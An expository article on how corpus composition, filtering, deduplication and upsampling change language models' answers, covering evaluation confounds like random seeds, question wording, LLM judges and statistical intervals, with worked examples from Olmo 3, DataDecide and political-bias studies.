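# How Changing or Filtering Training Data Alters the Answers of Language Models

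## Training data, filters and what a fair comparison holds fixed

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers start with a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights, and tune the weights until the network predicts a very large collection of writing well. This collection is the model's corpus. The developers' choices about which sources to include, in what proportions, and which documents to filter out make up the data recipe. Most of what a model can repeat about the world comes from its corpus, so a different recipe ought to produce different answers, both on questions of fact (when a war ended) and on contested questions (who was to blame for it). Researchers have to measure how large the difference is and which questions it affects.

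### How text becomes answers

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a widely used textbook, defines a language model as a system that assigns a probability to every possible next word, given the words so far. After "so long and thanks for", its example model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. In practice, models predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One 12-word German title in the book breaks into 27 tokens. To generate text, a program draws a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text.

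Training uses the same prediction step. At each position in the corpus the program compares the model's probabilities with the token that really came next, then shifts the weights slightly so that this token would have been more probable. The textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), *Agentic Large Language Models*, gives the quantity that training pushes up:

L(U) = Σ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁; Θ)

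Here uᵢ is the token at position i, the k tokens before it are the context, and Θ stands for the weights. A token to which the model assigned probability 0.5 contributes −0.69 to the sum, and one to which it assigned 0.01 contributes −4.6, so surprising text affects the weights most. Each token counts every time it appears, so the choice of training data influences the model by determining how often each claim is repeated. A claim that appears on ten thousand pages affects the weights far more often than a denial that appears on ten.

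Jurafsky and Martin explain that models trained to predict text can answer questions because the web is full of question-and-answer pages, which makes answers probable continuations of questions. After a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*, "Charles" is a likely next token, and "Darwin" is likely to follow it. Models also learn unwanted associations this way. A model trained on many instances of "the professor said that he" may link professors with men.

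Developers train language models in stages. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model learns to predict the next token on the bulk of the corpus. Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, puts the usual amount at 5 to more than 50 trillion tokens and says that laboratories gather and filter 10 to 20 times more text than they use. Midtraining is a shorter, late stage of pretraining on selected, higher-quality text, often heavy in code, mathematics and worked questions. The boundary between the two is loose, and *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) points out that "midtraining" has no standard definition. These two stages produce a base model.

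Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Instruction tuning trains the model to predict good responses to instructions. Preference alignment uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one that a person or another model preferred and one they rejected, and makes the preferred kind more probable. Many developers then add reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. The separate term "continued pretraining" means running more next-word training on a finished model, using additional text.

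A base model and a post-trained assistant can respond very differently to the same prompt. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, an early model was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old. It produced another request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old, which is a sensible continuation if the text is a list of exercises. In an example from Lambert, a base model was asked to complete a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It supplied George W. Bush and ran on to the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. A post-trained model gave the name in a full sentence, added the dates of Bush's two terms, and stopped. Both models gave the correct name, but post-training changed the form of the answer. On contested questions, post-training may also change the content, for instance by teaching the model to decline or to list several views,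 so a comparison of two corpora needs the same post-training on both sides.

### Where the text comes from

Most open corpora draw mainly on Common Crawl, a nonprofit's ongoing series of web snapshots, which are not a random sample of the web. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the crawl follows links from a list of addresses first crowdsourced in 2008, and that it favours wikis, news sites, blogs and other platforms where users post. English is by far its most common language.

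For a complete recipe the best place to look is Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its training data along with the models. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, list these sources for pretraining:

| Source | Tokens available | Tokens used | Share of the mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages from Common Crawl | 8.14 trillion | 4.51 trillion | 76.1% |
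| Academic PDFs | 972 billion | 805 billion | 13.6% |
| Program code | 137 billion | 409 billion | 6.89% |
| Mathematical web pages | 34.1 billion | 152 billion | 2.56% |
| Scientific papers with formulas | 21.4 billion | 50.8 billion | 0.86% |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.69 billion | 2.51 billion | 0.04% |

News and forums have no row of their own because they come in with the crawl, which brings in thousands of newspapers without the developer choosing any of them. Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) recount in *Organize the Web* that the makers of older corpora combined named sources, such as Wikipedia, Reddit and collections of books, and worried about how to balance them. Once models needed trillions of tokens, crawled pages far outweighed the other sources, and corpora appeared with no summary of their contents. To recover one, Wettig and colleagues built classifiers that sort pages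 by 24 topics and 24 formats.

Other inventories give a rough idea of what web crawls contain. *Data, Data Everywhere* (2024) reports that homepages, news articles and blogs together make up over 65% of web-crawl documents, and that finance, law and science are among the scarcest subjects. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) found that the largest single website in C4, an older filtered version of Common Crawl, was Google's patent archive. C4 also contained a good deal of text from Wikipedia and from news outlets such as the New York Times and Al Jazeera.

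### The filters

Filtering means using a rule or a classifier to remove documents or parts of documents. The simplest filters are blocklists of web addresses for spam and pornography, lists of forbidden words, and rules about length, repetition and stray symbols. These filters are easy to run but crude. For example, a word list cannot distinguish an insult from an article about insults.

Quality filters are meant to keep good writing, so they depend on a definition of it. One method trains a small language model on Wikipedia and discards pages that the model predicts too poorly. According to Ziems and colleagues, the remaining text is mostly standard American English in the third person and a neutral, semi-formal register, while minority dialects tend to be filtered out. A newer method uses a large model to score a sample of pages for educational value from 0 to 5, then trains a much smaller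 classifier to reproduce the scores across billions of pages. Developers keep pages that score above a threshold, commonly 3.

Such a classifier responds to style as well as substance. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to keep the information the same. Depending on the classifier, between 5 and 7 percent of the pages went from rejected to accepted. The rewriting may have changed some content too, but the shift suggests that the classifiers don't measure educational value alone.

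Safety filters remove hateful or sexual text, usually with a toxicity classifier. These classifiers often flag harmless writing in African American English. *Data, Data Everywhere* found that high-quality news reports on subjects like war and protest can also score as toxic. This matters for research on contested questions, because a filter designed without politics in mind can still remove some of the pages that cover political events.

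Deduplication removes repeated text. It saves computing time and keeps the model from memorising boilerplate, but it also changes how often a claim appears in the training data. If two hundred local papers print the same agency report, a strict deduplicator keeps only one copy, but it keeps all of two hundred separately written opinion columns.

These filters mostly keep or drop whole documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filter individual tokens instead, using medical knowledge as their test case. Their method could remove the passage on treating heatstroke from a long article about a marathon and keep the race report.

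### One page's path into a corpus

A newspaper report on a referendum, for example, would enter the Olmo 3 pipeline as a web page fetched by Common Crawl's software. An extraction program would remove the menus and code, leaving the text as one of 252.6 billion documents. The pipeline then removes documents from blocklisted addresses, then those that fail checks on length, symbols, internal repetition and common spam phrases, and finally those that a classifier does not identify as English. These steps remove about 85% of the collection and leave 38.8 billion documents.

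Deduplication comes next, in three passes. The first deletes exact copies, which make up two thirds of the remaining documents. The second finds near-copies, such as the same report under another newspaper's header, and keeps the one with the most recent crawl date. The third cuts passages of 500 bytes or more that recur across the corpus, keeping at least one occurrence of each. This leaves 9.7 billion documents.

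If the report hasn't been filtered out by this point, one classifier assigns it a topic, probably politics, and another gives it a quality score. The quality classifier was trained partly on conversations between people and chatbots, and on posts from a forum where users explain things in plain language, as examples of good text. The topic and score place the report in one of 480 bins, which determines how many times it appears in the training data. Ettinger and colleagues give an example in which the bottom 40% of a topic is removed and the top 5% appears seven times. Of the web documents that entered the filtering process, 3.15 billion, or roughly one in 80, reached the training mix.

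The developers set the proportions between topics by experimenting with many tiny models to find the mix that did best on tests of mathematics, code and knowledge. That mix gave a much larger share to science and software. Nobody tuned it on political questions, so any effect on answers about a referendum is incidental.

### Three ways to change a corpus

Experimenters can replace one source with another, remove text, or add text. These changes are easy to confuse because a training run uses a fixed number of tokens, so a larger share for one source means a smaller share for the others.

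Swapping replaces, for example, a billion tokens of one newspaper with a billion tokens of another. This has the advantage of keeping the amount of training data constant, but it only compares the two newspapers with each other. If the models' answers then differ, the experiment alone cannot show which newspaper caused the difference.

When text is removed from a corpus, the model either trains on less text overall or trains on more text from the remaining sources to make up the difference. In the second case, removing a source with share s raises another source's share from w to w/(1 − s). For example, if news is 10% of the corpus and forums are 8%, removing news raises forums to 8.9%. This side effect is negligible for a narrow removal, such as every page that mentions one event, but may not be for a broad one.

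Adding text, or upsampling, raises the share of one kind of writing through new documents or extra copies of old ones. If a source makes up a share s of the data, including it k times raises its share to ks/(1 − s + ks) and shrinks the share of everything else. For example, five copies of a source that held 1% would make up about 4.8%. The Olmo 3 table shows this at full scale, since the mix contains about three times as many tokens of code as the developers had collected. New documents add varied wordings of a claim, whereas copies repeat the same sentences and make the model more likely to memorize them.

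### The quantity every study is after

Suppose researchers train one model on corpus A and another on corpus B, and score the answers of both. The score might be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, or 1 for agreeing with a political statement and 0 for disagreeing. The data effect is the average difference:

Data effect = E[Y(A) − Y(B)]

The effect of training on corpus A instead of corpus B is E[Y(A) − Y(B)], where Y(A) is the score of an answer from the model trained on A, Y(B) is the score from the model trained on B, and E is the average over questions, wordings of each question and repeated training runs. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) takes this notation from the statistics of cause and effect, with the data mixture in place of a medical treatment. If model A agrees with 60% of a set of statements and model B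 with 53%, the estimated effect is seven percentage points. A corpus that pushes answers left on taxes and right on immigration might show an average effect of zero because the two shifts cancel out.

A difference between two models' answers can be attributed to their training data only if everything else is the same: the architecture, the computing power used, the number of tokens and all later training. Wettig and colleagues held most of this fixed when they compared data mixtures, giving every model a billion parameters and 29 billion tokens. Researchers can compare the two base models to measure what they learned from the corpus, or put both through identical post-training and compare the resulting assistants to measure what a user would notice. Both comparisons are valid, but they may give different numbers.

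A developer can train the same model twice on different data, so the main obstacle to a fair comparison is money. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that training one 32-billion-parameter model took 56 days and about $2.75 million in computing, excluding the research that came before. A comparison needs two such models, and preferably several of each, because the random seed (the number that sets the chance elements of a run) can also change answers. Frauen and colleagues say that full retraining for every candidate data mixture is often infeasible, which seems fair. The companies that could afford it mostly keep their training data private. Van Duijn and colleagues observe that commercial developers leave the data recipe out of their technical reports for business reasons, so outsiders cannot tell what the two datasets were or repeat the comparison.

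Researchers therefore use five designs, listed here from most to least controlled. Those at the top usually involve small models, and those at the bottom involve the systems people actually use.

1. Training from scratch. Researchers train two or more models that differ only in their corpus, usually at a small size so that they can afford it.
2. Continued pretraining. Researchers take one finished model and train copies of it on different additional texts, ideally with a further copy that gets the same amount of ordinary web text, so that the effect of extra training does not pass for the effect of the new source.
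3. Crossing training stages. Researchers combine different pretraining corpora with different kinds of post-training and check which of the two the answers follow.
4. Matching corpora to models. Researchers measure which side documents in a published corpus take on an issue and compare that with the answers of models trained on it, a comparison that loses force where corpora overlap in their political content.
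5. Auditing deployed systems. Researchers question finished products from outside, without control of the training, and try to infer the role of the data from differences between developers, countries or languages, each of which brings confounds: other differences that could explain the same answers.

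## What else can make two models answer differently

The seven-point gap in the earlier example, between a model trained on corpus A and one trained on corpus B, could have causes other than the text. Some of these confounds arise in training, so choosing the questions more carefully will not remove them. Others come from the questions or from how researchers score the answers.

### Chance in training

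Two training runs on the same corpus produce different models because the random seed changes the starting weights and the order of the documents. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) separated these two effects by training small models with new starting weights, a new data order, or both. Changing only the starting weights or only the data order produced nearly as much variation in prediction error as changing both (standard deviations of 0.0076 and 0.0072, against 0.0082). Giving two models the same starting weights therefore removes little of the noise when their corpora differ, because changing the corpus always changes what the model reads at each step.

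Let s be the standard deviation of a model's score across runs on one corpus. If the runs are independent and both corpora give the same spread, the variances add:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) = s² + s² = 2s²

If the score from a single run has a standard deviation of s, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of s√2, or about 1.41s. When s is 3 points, that is 4.2 points, and two models trained on identical text will differ by more than 8 points about one time in twenty. A seven-point gap would therefore be weak evidence that the training data changed the answers. Repeating the training n times per corpus reduces the standard deviation of the difference between the two averages to s√(2/n), so five runs each would bring 4.2 points down to 1.9.

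Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, describe what happens without this control. They gave finished models further training to reason in Greek and spent weeks interpreting differences between their data recipes. Then they retrained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. That range was wider than any data effect they had been interpreting, and they withdrew five conclusions. To find out how many runs they would have needed, they used a standard formula for detecting a true difference Δ nine times out of ten:

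n ≥ 2 × ((1.96 + 1.28) × s / Δ)²

If s is 4.4 points, as they estimate, detecting an effect of 6.3 points takes about 11 runs per recipe, and detecting one of 3.2 points takes about 40. The estimate is imprecise because it comes from only three runs (its 95% interval is 2.3 to 27.7 points), and those runs' scores measured accuracy, not opinion. Still, few studies of training data have the budget for even 11 runs per recipe.

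Models with similar averages can also give different individual answers. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci et al., 2025) found only moderate agreement on individual answers between models that differed only in their seed. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) reports that such models differ more in their predictions of rare words and content words than of common function words. Names of politicians and places are content words, and many are rare.

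*ReScraper* (2026), a paper on cleaning web pages, trains five small models on each of two cleaned corpora to check whether the difference in scores exceeds the variation between repeated runs. The average benchmark scores were 0.154 and 0.142, with a standard deviation below 0.004 for each corpus, and every model trained on the better corpus outscored every model trained on the other. Because of the cost of training, the paper repeated runs only at the smallest model size.

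### A smaller corpus

If a filter removes 40% of a 100-billion-token corpus, the developer can train on the remaining 60 billion tokens once or, to keep the original training length, go through them 1.67 times on average. Either the shorter training or the added repetition could change the model's answers, whatever the removed documents were about.

The remedy is to build a second corpus by removing the same number of tokens at random. Kirouane and Petrocheilos used this control in their fine-tuning work. They scored 62,562 training examples by how much real reasoning each displayed, kept the best 15,607, and predicted that a model trained on those would score more than two points higher. It scored 69.5, the same as a model trained on everything. A model trained on 15,607 examples drawn at random scored 69.0, so almost any quarter of the data would have done about as well.

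A control that removes random pages has a weakness when the filter targets a subject. Removing every page about a referendum, for example, also removes a lot of general political writing, which a random draw would mostly leave in. A stricter control removes an equal amount of political text on other topics.

### Filters that remove more than their target

Researchers may also misdescribe what a filter removed. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz rewrote pages in the style of Wikipedia, sorted the pages into 26 subject areas, and scored both versions with the same quality classifier. The rewritten pages scored higher on average in every subject. The original pages' scores also varied widely by subject, with science near the top, so filtering at a fixed threshold changes the mix of subjects as well as the style of the prose.

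The problem comes partly from the classifier's training examples, which were scored by a language model. When people rated 100 pages using the same instructions, their scores averaged 0.77 points lower on the 0-to-5 scale. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz chose those pages because rewriting had changed their scores the most, so the typical gap may be smaller. They also didn't train a model on the filtered text, so their study doesn't show how much these scoring differences change a model's answers.

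Cruder filters had the same problem years earlier. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, the 2021 study of C4, found that the corpus's list of banned words had disproportionately removed text by and about minorities. Frauen and colleagues treat the loss of dialect to toxicity filters as selection bias.

If a model trained without toxic text gives different answers about policing, the cause may be the missing insults or the missing posts from neighbourhoods with a lot of police. Researchers can check by sorting the removed documents by topic and dialect, then building a comparison corpus that keeps the toxic text but drops other documents with the same mix of topics and dialects.

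### Text from other models

Recent web pages contain a lot of chatbot prose, and developers also add model-written text on purpose. Some use a language model to rewrite web pages in a cleaner style before training. If that model tends to soften claims or add the other side's view, it will do so across millions of pages, and the new model will learn from the rewritten text.

Model-generated text becomes a confound when one corpus contains more of it than the other. News from 2025 differs from news from 2019 both in the events it covers and in how much of it chatbots drafted. In the Greek project, 98.5% of the reasoning examples were synthetic, and two commercial models from a single family wrote many of them. Kirouane and Petrocheilos kept a generated example only if its final answer matched a known correct one. This works for mathematics, but a question about immigration has no known correct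 answer, so a similar check would not filter out the generating model's slant.

The simplest control is to take both corpora from the same period, ideally from before chatbots became common. If the experiment needs synthetic text, the same model should write it for both corpora under the same instructions, so that any slant the model adds is more likely to be the same in both.

### Wording, answer order and forced choice

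Early studies of political bias mostly gave language models questionnaires designed for people. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) examined the most popular one, the Political Compass Test, which has 62 statements and four possible answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. Ten of the 12 earlier studies they reviewed instructed models to pick one of the four. Without that instruction, three of the four GPT models they tested gave no valid answer to any statement, and the most compliant of all the models tested gave a valid answer about three quarters of the time.

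The forced answers also changed with the wording of the request. Röttger and colleagues tried ten phrasings of the same request, for instance asking for the model's "view" or its "thoughts". GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers on 23 of the 62 statements, and a small Mistral model did so on 14. When the researchers asked for free text, such as a blog post, GPT-3.5 went from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on 19 statements and Mistral on 23. Neither model went from mostly disagreeing to mostly agreeing on any statement, which suggests that the multiple-choice format produced some of the agreement.

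Those models are old now, but newer ones have the same problem. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, gave the same test to eight newer models in 300 combinations of language, phrasing, answer format and option order. They calculated that a model that always picked the first option would score +4.36 on a social scale from −10 to +10, which would make it look distinctly authoritarian regardless of the statements' content. To cancel out such biases, they averaged over four arrangements of the options and their labels.

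With this fix, a model that ignores the statements lands exactly in the centre. The smallest model, with a billion weights, did this. Half of its answers pointed in the libertarian-left direction, the rate expected from guessing, compared with about 70% for the largest model in the same family. This matters for experiments that train models from scratch, since those models are usually small. If two such models both score as centrist, the corpora may have had no effect, or the models may be unable to take the test.

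Word choice can shift answers in a consistent direction. Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, asked ten models matched questions that differed only in contested terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". The models tended to move toward the side whose vocabulary the question used:

| What changed | Result |
|---|---|
| Contested terms, seven open-weight models | 16.9% of matched pairs switched sides |
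| Contested terms, three closed models | 4.2% of matched pairs switched sides |
| Contested terms, all ten models | average shift of 0.74 points on a five-point scale |
| A political premise in the question, all ten models | average shift of 1.14 points |
| User described as liberal or as conservative, eight models | gap of 0.61 to 1.48 points |

Contested terms are not perfect synonyms, so some of these shifts may reflect a difference in meaning. But a researcher who borrows questions from one side's campaign material will partly measure how much the wording moves a model's answers toward that side.

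Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues (2026), in *Political Plasticity*, tried to shift models' answers to 200 yes-or-no questions about economic and personal freedom. Telling a model to take a left or right position had little effect in most cases. Putting a few answered political questions before the test question had much more. When they reversed the questions so that "yes" became the conservative answer, most models moved in the opposite direction from the one expected. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that the models' training data included similar questionnaires. A simpler explanation may be that the left-wing examples just made "yes" more likely, which would make the model look more liberal on the original questions and more conservative on the reversed ones. Their last experiment mixed both versions, which guards against this.

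Models do have some stable positions. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) compared nine models on 24 issues under several prompting methods, and the stance never changed in 118 of the 216 model-issue combinations.

The effect of the question's language is harder to judge. In *Clash of Languages* (2026), a test of 11 models in 16 languages, the choice of language moved the models' neutral point about three times as much as the choice of model did. Debevc and colleagues used a different measure and found shifts of only 0.5 to 0.8 points on their 20-point scale. Both results are reasons to ask the two models questions in the same language. Subtracting a fixed correction for each language won't work, because nearly all of the language effect in *Clash of Languages* depended on the topic.

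The general control is to ask both models every question in several phrasings, in both directions and with the options reordered, and to collect some free text. A wording effect that is equal in both models cancels out when their answers are compared. If one corpus has made its model more sensitive to wording, the gap between the models depends on the phrasing and has to be reported separately for each one.

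### Base models without usable answers

Before post-training, a model may fail a questionnaire for reasons unrelated to politics. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested more than 780 saved versions of models from different points in training. The early versions often gave no valid answer even after five worked examples, so Yahia and colleagues compared the probabilities of paired sentences, such as one calling Italians lazy and one calling them diligent. This method works at any stage of training, but it measures an association that may never appear in the model's answers to users who ask about Italians.

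Base models that do answer can look politically moderate when they are only guessing. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) coded answers to 46 survey items as −1 for liberal and +1 for conservative, then computed their variance. The maximum of 1 means an even split. The base version of Falcon 3 scored 0.97 and the post-trained version 0.67. Guessing would produce a score near 1, but so would a stable mixture of liberal and conservative views, and the variance alone can't distinguish them. If the base model was guessing, a researcher comparing the versions could conclude that post-training created a leaning, when it may only have made an existing one measurable.

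How researchers count neutral answers can also affect a comparison between two models. In *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026), three base models gave neutral answers at most 5.1% of the time, while their post-trained versions did so 11.4% to 22.1% of the time. For Qwen2.5-14B, post-training lowered the consistency of its stances from 56.5% to 54.2% when neutral and unsure answers counted, but raised it from 63.0% to 70.3% when they did not. Because this choice can reverse the result, researchers should decide in advance whether these answers count, and report both figures.

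Two other methods do not require the model to answer directly. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (Lerner and Yvon, 2026) measures a model's perplexity on speeches and manifestos from different parties. Perplexity is high when the model assigns low probability to a text. The measure works for both base and post-trained models, but it shows how predictable a party's language is to the model, not whether the model would endorse the party. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) gives the model one person's answers to most of a questionnaire and has it predict the rest. With so many examples, even a base model gives valid answers. However, the smaller models in that study did not consistently beat guessing the most common answer.

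### Judges with leanings of their own

Researchers usually use another language model to score free-text answers. This LLM judge has its own corpus and post-training, which influence what it rates as neutral. It may also respond to irrelevant features. If a judge gives higher scores to long answers and one corpus produces a wordier model, the scores will show a data effect that has nothing to do with content. Frauen and colleagues point out that judging more examples doesn't help here, since it only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

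Macmillan-Scott and colleagues scored their free-text answers with three judges. For the open-weight models, the share of answers that switched sides with the terminology ranged from 7.8% to 20.5% depending on the judge. But all 60 framing effects were positive and significant under each judge. A single judge may therefore be enough to establish which way a model moved, but not how often it changed sides.

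Judges are more accurate on simpler tasks. Röttger and colleagues had GPT-4 label answers as agreeing, disagreeing or neither, and its labels matched human ones in at least 99% of 200 cases. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues asked judges to place answers on a five-point scale, and the judges' median fell on the same side as the human consensus for 80.5% of 200 sampled answers. Studies can limit judge error by using judges from several developers, hiding which model wrote each answer, and having people score a sample from both models. The sample needs to cover both because judge errors distort the comparison more when they are more frequent for one model.

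### Search, blocking and hidden instructions

A chatbot on a website is a model plus other software. The service may search the web and give the results to the model, add instructions that the user never sees, or block a topic before the model receives the question, as some Chinese services do. Two products built on identical weights could give opposite answers about yesterday's election because only one of them looked it up. Bianchi and colleagues list safety layers, default settings and processing before or after the model among the things that can change results between platforms. Updates can also make answers collected in June differ from those collected in March.

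Researchers can remove most of these influences by downloading the weights and running the model themselves. With a closed model, the best they can do is use the developer's programming interface with search turned off, note the exact version, and question all the models in the same week. The developer may still apply some filtering. If so, the study has measured the model and the filtering together, and training data is only one possible explanation for the answers.

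### A worked example with 150 questions

Suppose researchers train model A on corpus A and model B on corpus B, ask both the same 150 questions, and have a judge pick the answer in each pair that is kinder to the government. The judge picks model A's answer 120 times, or 80%. The standard error of a share p from n independent questions is √(p(1 − p)/n), which here is √(0.8 × 0.2/150), or 0.033. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of about plus or minus 6 points, from 74% to 86%. The whole interval is well above 50%, so the two models clearly differ.

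The interval is calculated as if the 150 questions were drawn at random from all the similar questions the researchers could have asked. It shows how far the 80% might move if they drew another 150 and put them to the same two models. It is too narrow if the questions are not independent. For example, if they cover 15 topics in ten phrasings each, and every phrasing of a topic gives the same winner, there are only 15 independent results and the interval should be plus or minus 20 points. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues allowed for this by grouping their results by topic, and 38 of their 40 wording and premise effects remained significant.

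Asking both models the same questions makes the comparison more precise, because hard or loaded questions affect both. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) calls this a free gain in precision and recommends calculating the error from the difference between the models on each question. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) considers two models that each get about half the questions right on a 164-question coding test. If the analysis ignores the pairing, their scores must differ by 11 points for the gap to be significant. With pairing and several answers averaged per question, 2 to 4 points are enough.

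None of this accounts for chance in training. The formula for the interval includes the number of questions but not the number of training runs, and there was only one run per corpus. With 15,000 questions, the interval would shrink to plus or minus 0.6 points but still wouldn't reflect how much results vary between runs. Two models trained on the same corpus with different seeds might also split 80 to 20. If one seed happens to produce a slightly more deferential tone on most topics, a judge that must always name a winner will turn that small difference into a lopsided score.

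To learn about the corpora, the researchers would have to retrain both models with new seeds and repeat the comparison. Suppose five such pairs give 80%, 62%, 71%, 55% and 84%. The average is 70%, and the 95% interval based on their spread runs from about 55% to 85%. Corpus A still seems to produce the kinder model, but this is far less certain than the original 6 points implied. As Wang points out, repeated runs on a fixed set of questions leave out the variation that comes from the choice of questions, so a complete estimate has to vary both the runs and the questions.

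## Models trained from scratch on different collections of text

Training models from scratch gives researchers full control over the corpus. Most have made small changes, such as dropping one source, tightening one filter or adjusting a proportion, and most of these changes affect a model's scores about as much as retraining on the same text would. A few have replaced the whole corpus with text from another century. This affects scores much more, but it changes so many things at once that the cause is hard to identify.

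In one of the first broad comparisons, *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Longpre and colleagues trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters each, varying the age of the text, the filters and the mix of sources. Models did worse when their training text and the test questions came from different years, and later fine-tuning did not make up the loss. Filters had mixed effects. A toxicity filter, for example, made models less likely to write toxic text but worse at recognising it.

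### Twenty-five recipes for one model

DataDecide, a suite of models that Magnusson, Tai and colleagues released in 2025, allows a cleaner comparison across 25 data recipes. The models discussed here have about a billion parameters, and each trained on 100 billion tokens with the same architecture, learning rate and number of steps. Some recipes are whole corpora, such as C4. Others are Dolma 1.7, an open corpus from the Allen Institute for AI, with one source removed. The rest apply stricter quality filters or blend Dolma with DCLM-Baseline, a heavily filtered version of Common Crawl.

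Yahia and colleagues ran all 25 models through two tests of stereotypes. CrowS-Pairs has 1,677 pairs of sentences such as "Old people can't learn new tricks" and the same sentence about young people. StereoSet, in the version they used, has 2,106 pairs. In both tests the score is the share of pairs in which the model finds the stereotyped sentence more probable:

Score = (1/N) Σ 1[ log P(stereotyped) / length > log P(opposite) / length ]

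Here N is the number of pairs, and the bracket equals 1 when the inequality holds and 0 when it doesn't. Dividing by length in bytes stops a sentence from losing just because it is longer. A score of 50% means the model preferred the stereotype in half the pairs.

To find out how much scores vary by chance, Yahia and colleagues also tested ten copies of Pythia 410M, a smaller model, that differed only in their random seed. The standard deviation across the ten was 1.21 points on CrowS-Pairs and 0.84 on StereoSet. The difference between two runs has a standard deviation √2 times as large, so two models trained on identical text should differ by less than this in 95% of cases:

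CrowS-Pairs: 1.96 × √2 × 1.21 = 3.4 points

StereoSet: 1.96 × √2 × 0.84 = 2.3 points

The table compares these limits with the effects of ten changes of recipe.

| Starting corpus | Change | CrowS-Pairs | StereoSet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 1.7 | Remove Reddit | +0.12 | −0.57 |
| Dolma 1.7 | Remove FLAN (tasks written as instructions) | −0.89 | +0.43 |
| Dolma 1.7 | Remove code | +0.90 | +0.62 |
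| Dolma 1.7 | Remove code and mathematics | +0.30 | +0.62 |
| Falcon+CC (web pages) | Keep top 10% by DCLM quality classifier | +3.70 | +2.00 |
| Falcon+CC (web pages) | Keep top 20% by DCLM quality classifier | +2.39 | +1.05 |
| DCLM-Baseline | Keep top 10% by DCLM quality classifier | −1.85 | +1.00 |
| DCLM-Baseline | Keep top 20% by DCLM quality classifier | +0.30 | +0.85 |
| DCLM-Baseline | Keep top 10% by FineWeb-Edu classifier | −3.75 | −1.62 |
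| DCLM-Baseline | Keep top 3% by FineWeb-Edu classifier | −7.15 | −1.95 |
| Any | Chance alone (95% range) | ±3.4 | ±2.3 |

Seventeen of the 20 effects lie inside the chance range. Two of the other three are only just outside it, and about one in 20 would fall outside by chance anyway. Across all 25 recipes, CrowS-Pairs scores have a standard deviation of 1.77 points, which is a variance of 3.13. Seeds alone would produce a variance of 1.21², or 1.46, so chance could account for nearly half of the variance. On StereoSet it could account for slightly more than half.

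These calculations use the seed variation of a different model, Pythia 410M, which is about a quarter of the size of the DataDecide models and was trained on three times as many tokens from a different corpus. The DataDecide models may vary more or less from run to run, and Yahia and colleagues had only one run of each recipe. Size also affects the scores. The billion-parameter Pythia scored more than 4 points higher on CrowS-Pairs than the standard 410M version trained on the same corpus, a larger difference than nine of the ten changes in the table produced.

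### Single sources and single stereotypes

Chance has a larger effect on scores for individual types of stereotype than on the overall score. On CrowS-Pairs, the scores for stereotypes about physical appearance ranged from 45.83% to 65.28% across the ten seeds, a gap of 19.44 points. Only 72 of the pairs concern appearance, so this gap amounts to 14 pairs. Still, someone who thought the highest and lowest runs came from different corpora would have reported that training data had a large effect on stereotyping about appearance.

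Removing a single source had mixed effects on the bias scores. Removing Reddit from Dolma brought the gender scores closer to 50% on both tests, which fits the common view of Reddit as a source of sexist text, but it moved the race scores in opposite directions. Removing FLAN lowered the overall CrowS-Pairs score but raised the score for physical appearance.

All four removals from Dolma raised the appearance score, but Yahia and colleagues compared all four with the same unaltered Dolma model. If that one run happened to score low, every comparison with it would show an increase. Even if the removals had no effect, the unaltered model would have the lowest of the five scores a fifth of the time.

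Mixtures are more informative because they form a series. Yahia and colleagues had scores for five blends of Dolma and DCLM-Baseline:

| Share of DCLM-Baseline | CrowS-Pairs | StereoSet |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 56.17 | 60.97 |
| 25% | 57.66 | 61.82 |
| 50% | 58.56 | 61.40 |
| 75% | 58.62 | 63.49 |
| 100% | 59.15 | 61.92 |

The StereoSet scores go up and down, and the highest comes from a mixture of the two corpora. The CrowS-Pairs scores rise at every step. The total rise of 2.98 points could arise by chance between two runs, but if the mixture made no difference, five runs would fall into this exact order only once in 120 times. This is decent evidence of a small effect, though some series will rise this steadily by chance if enough are examined.

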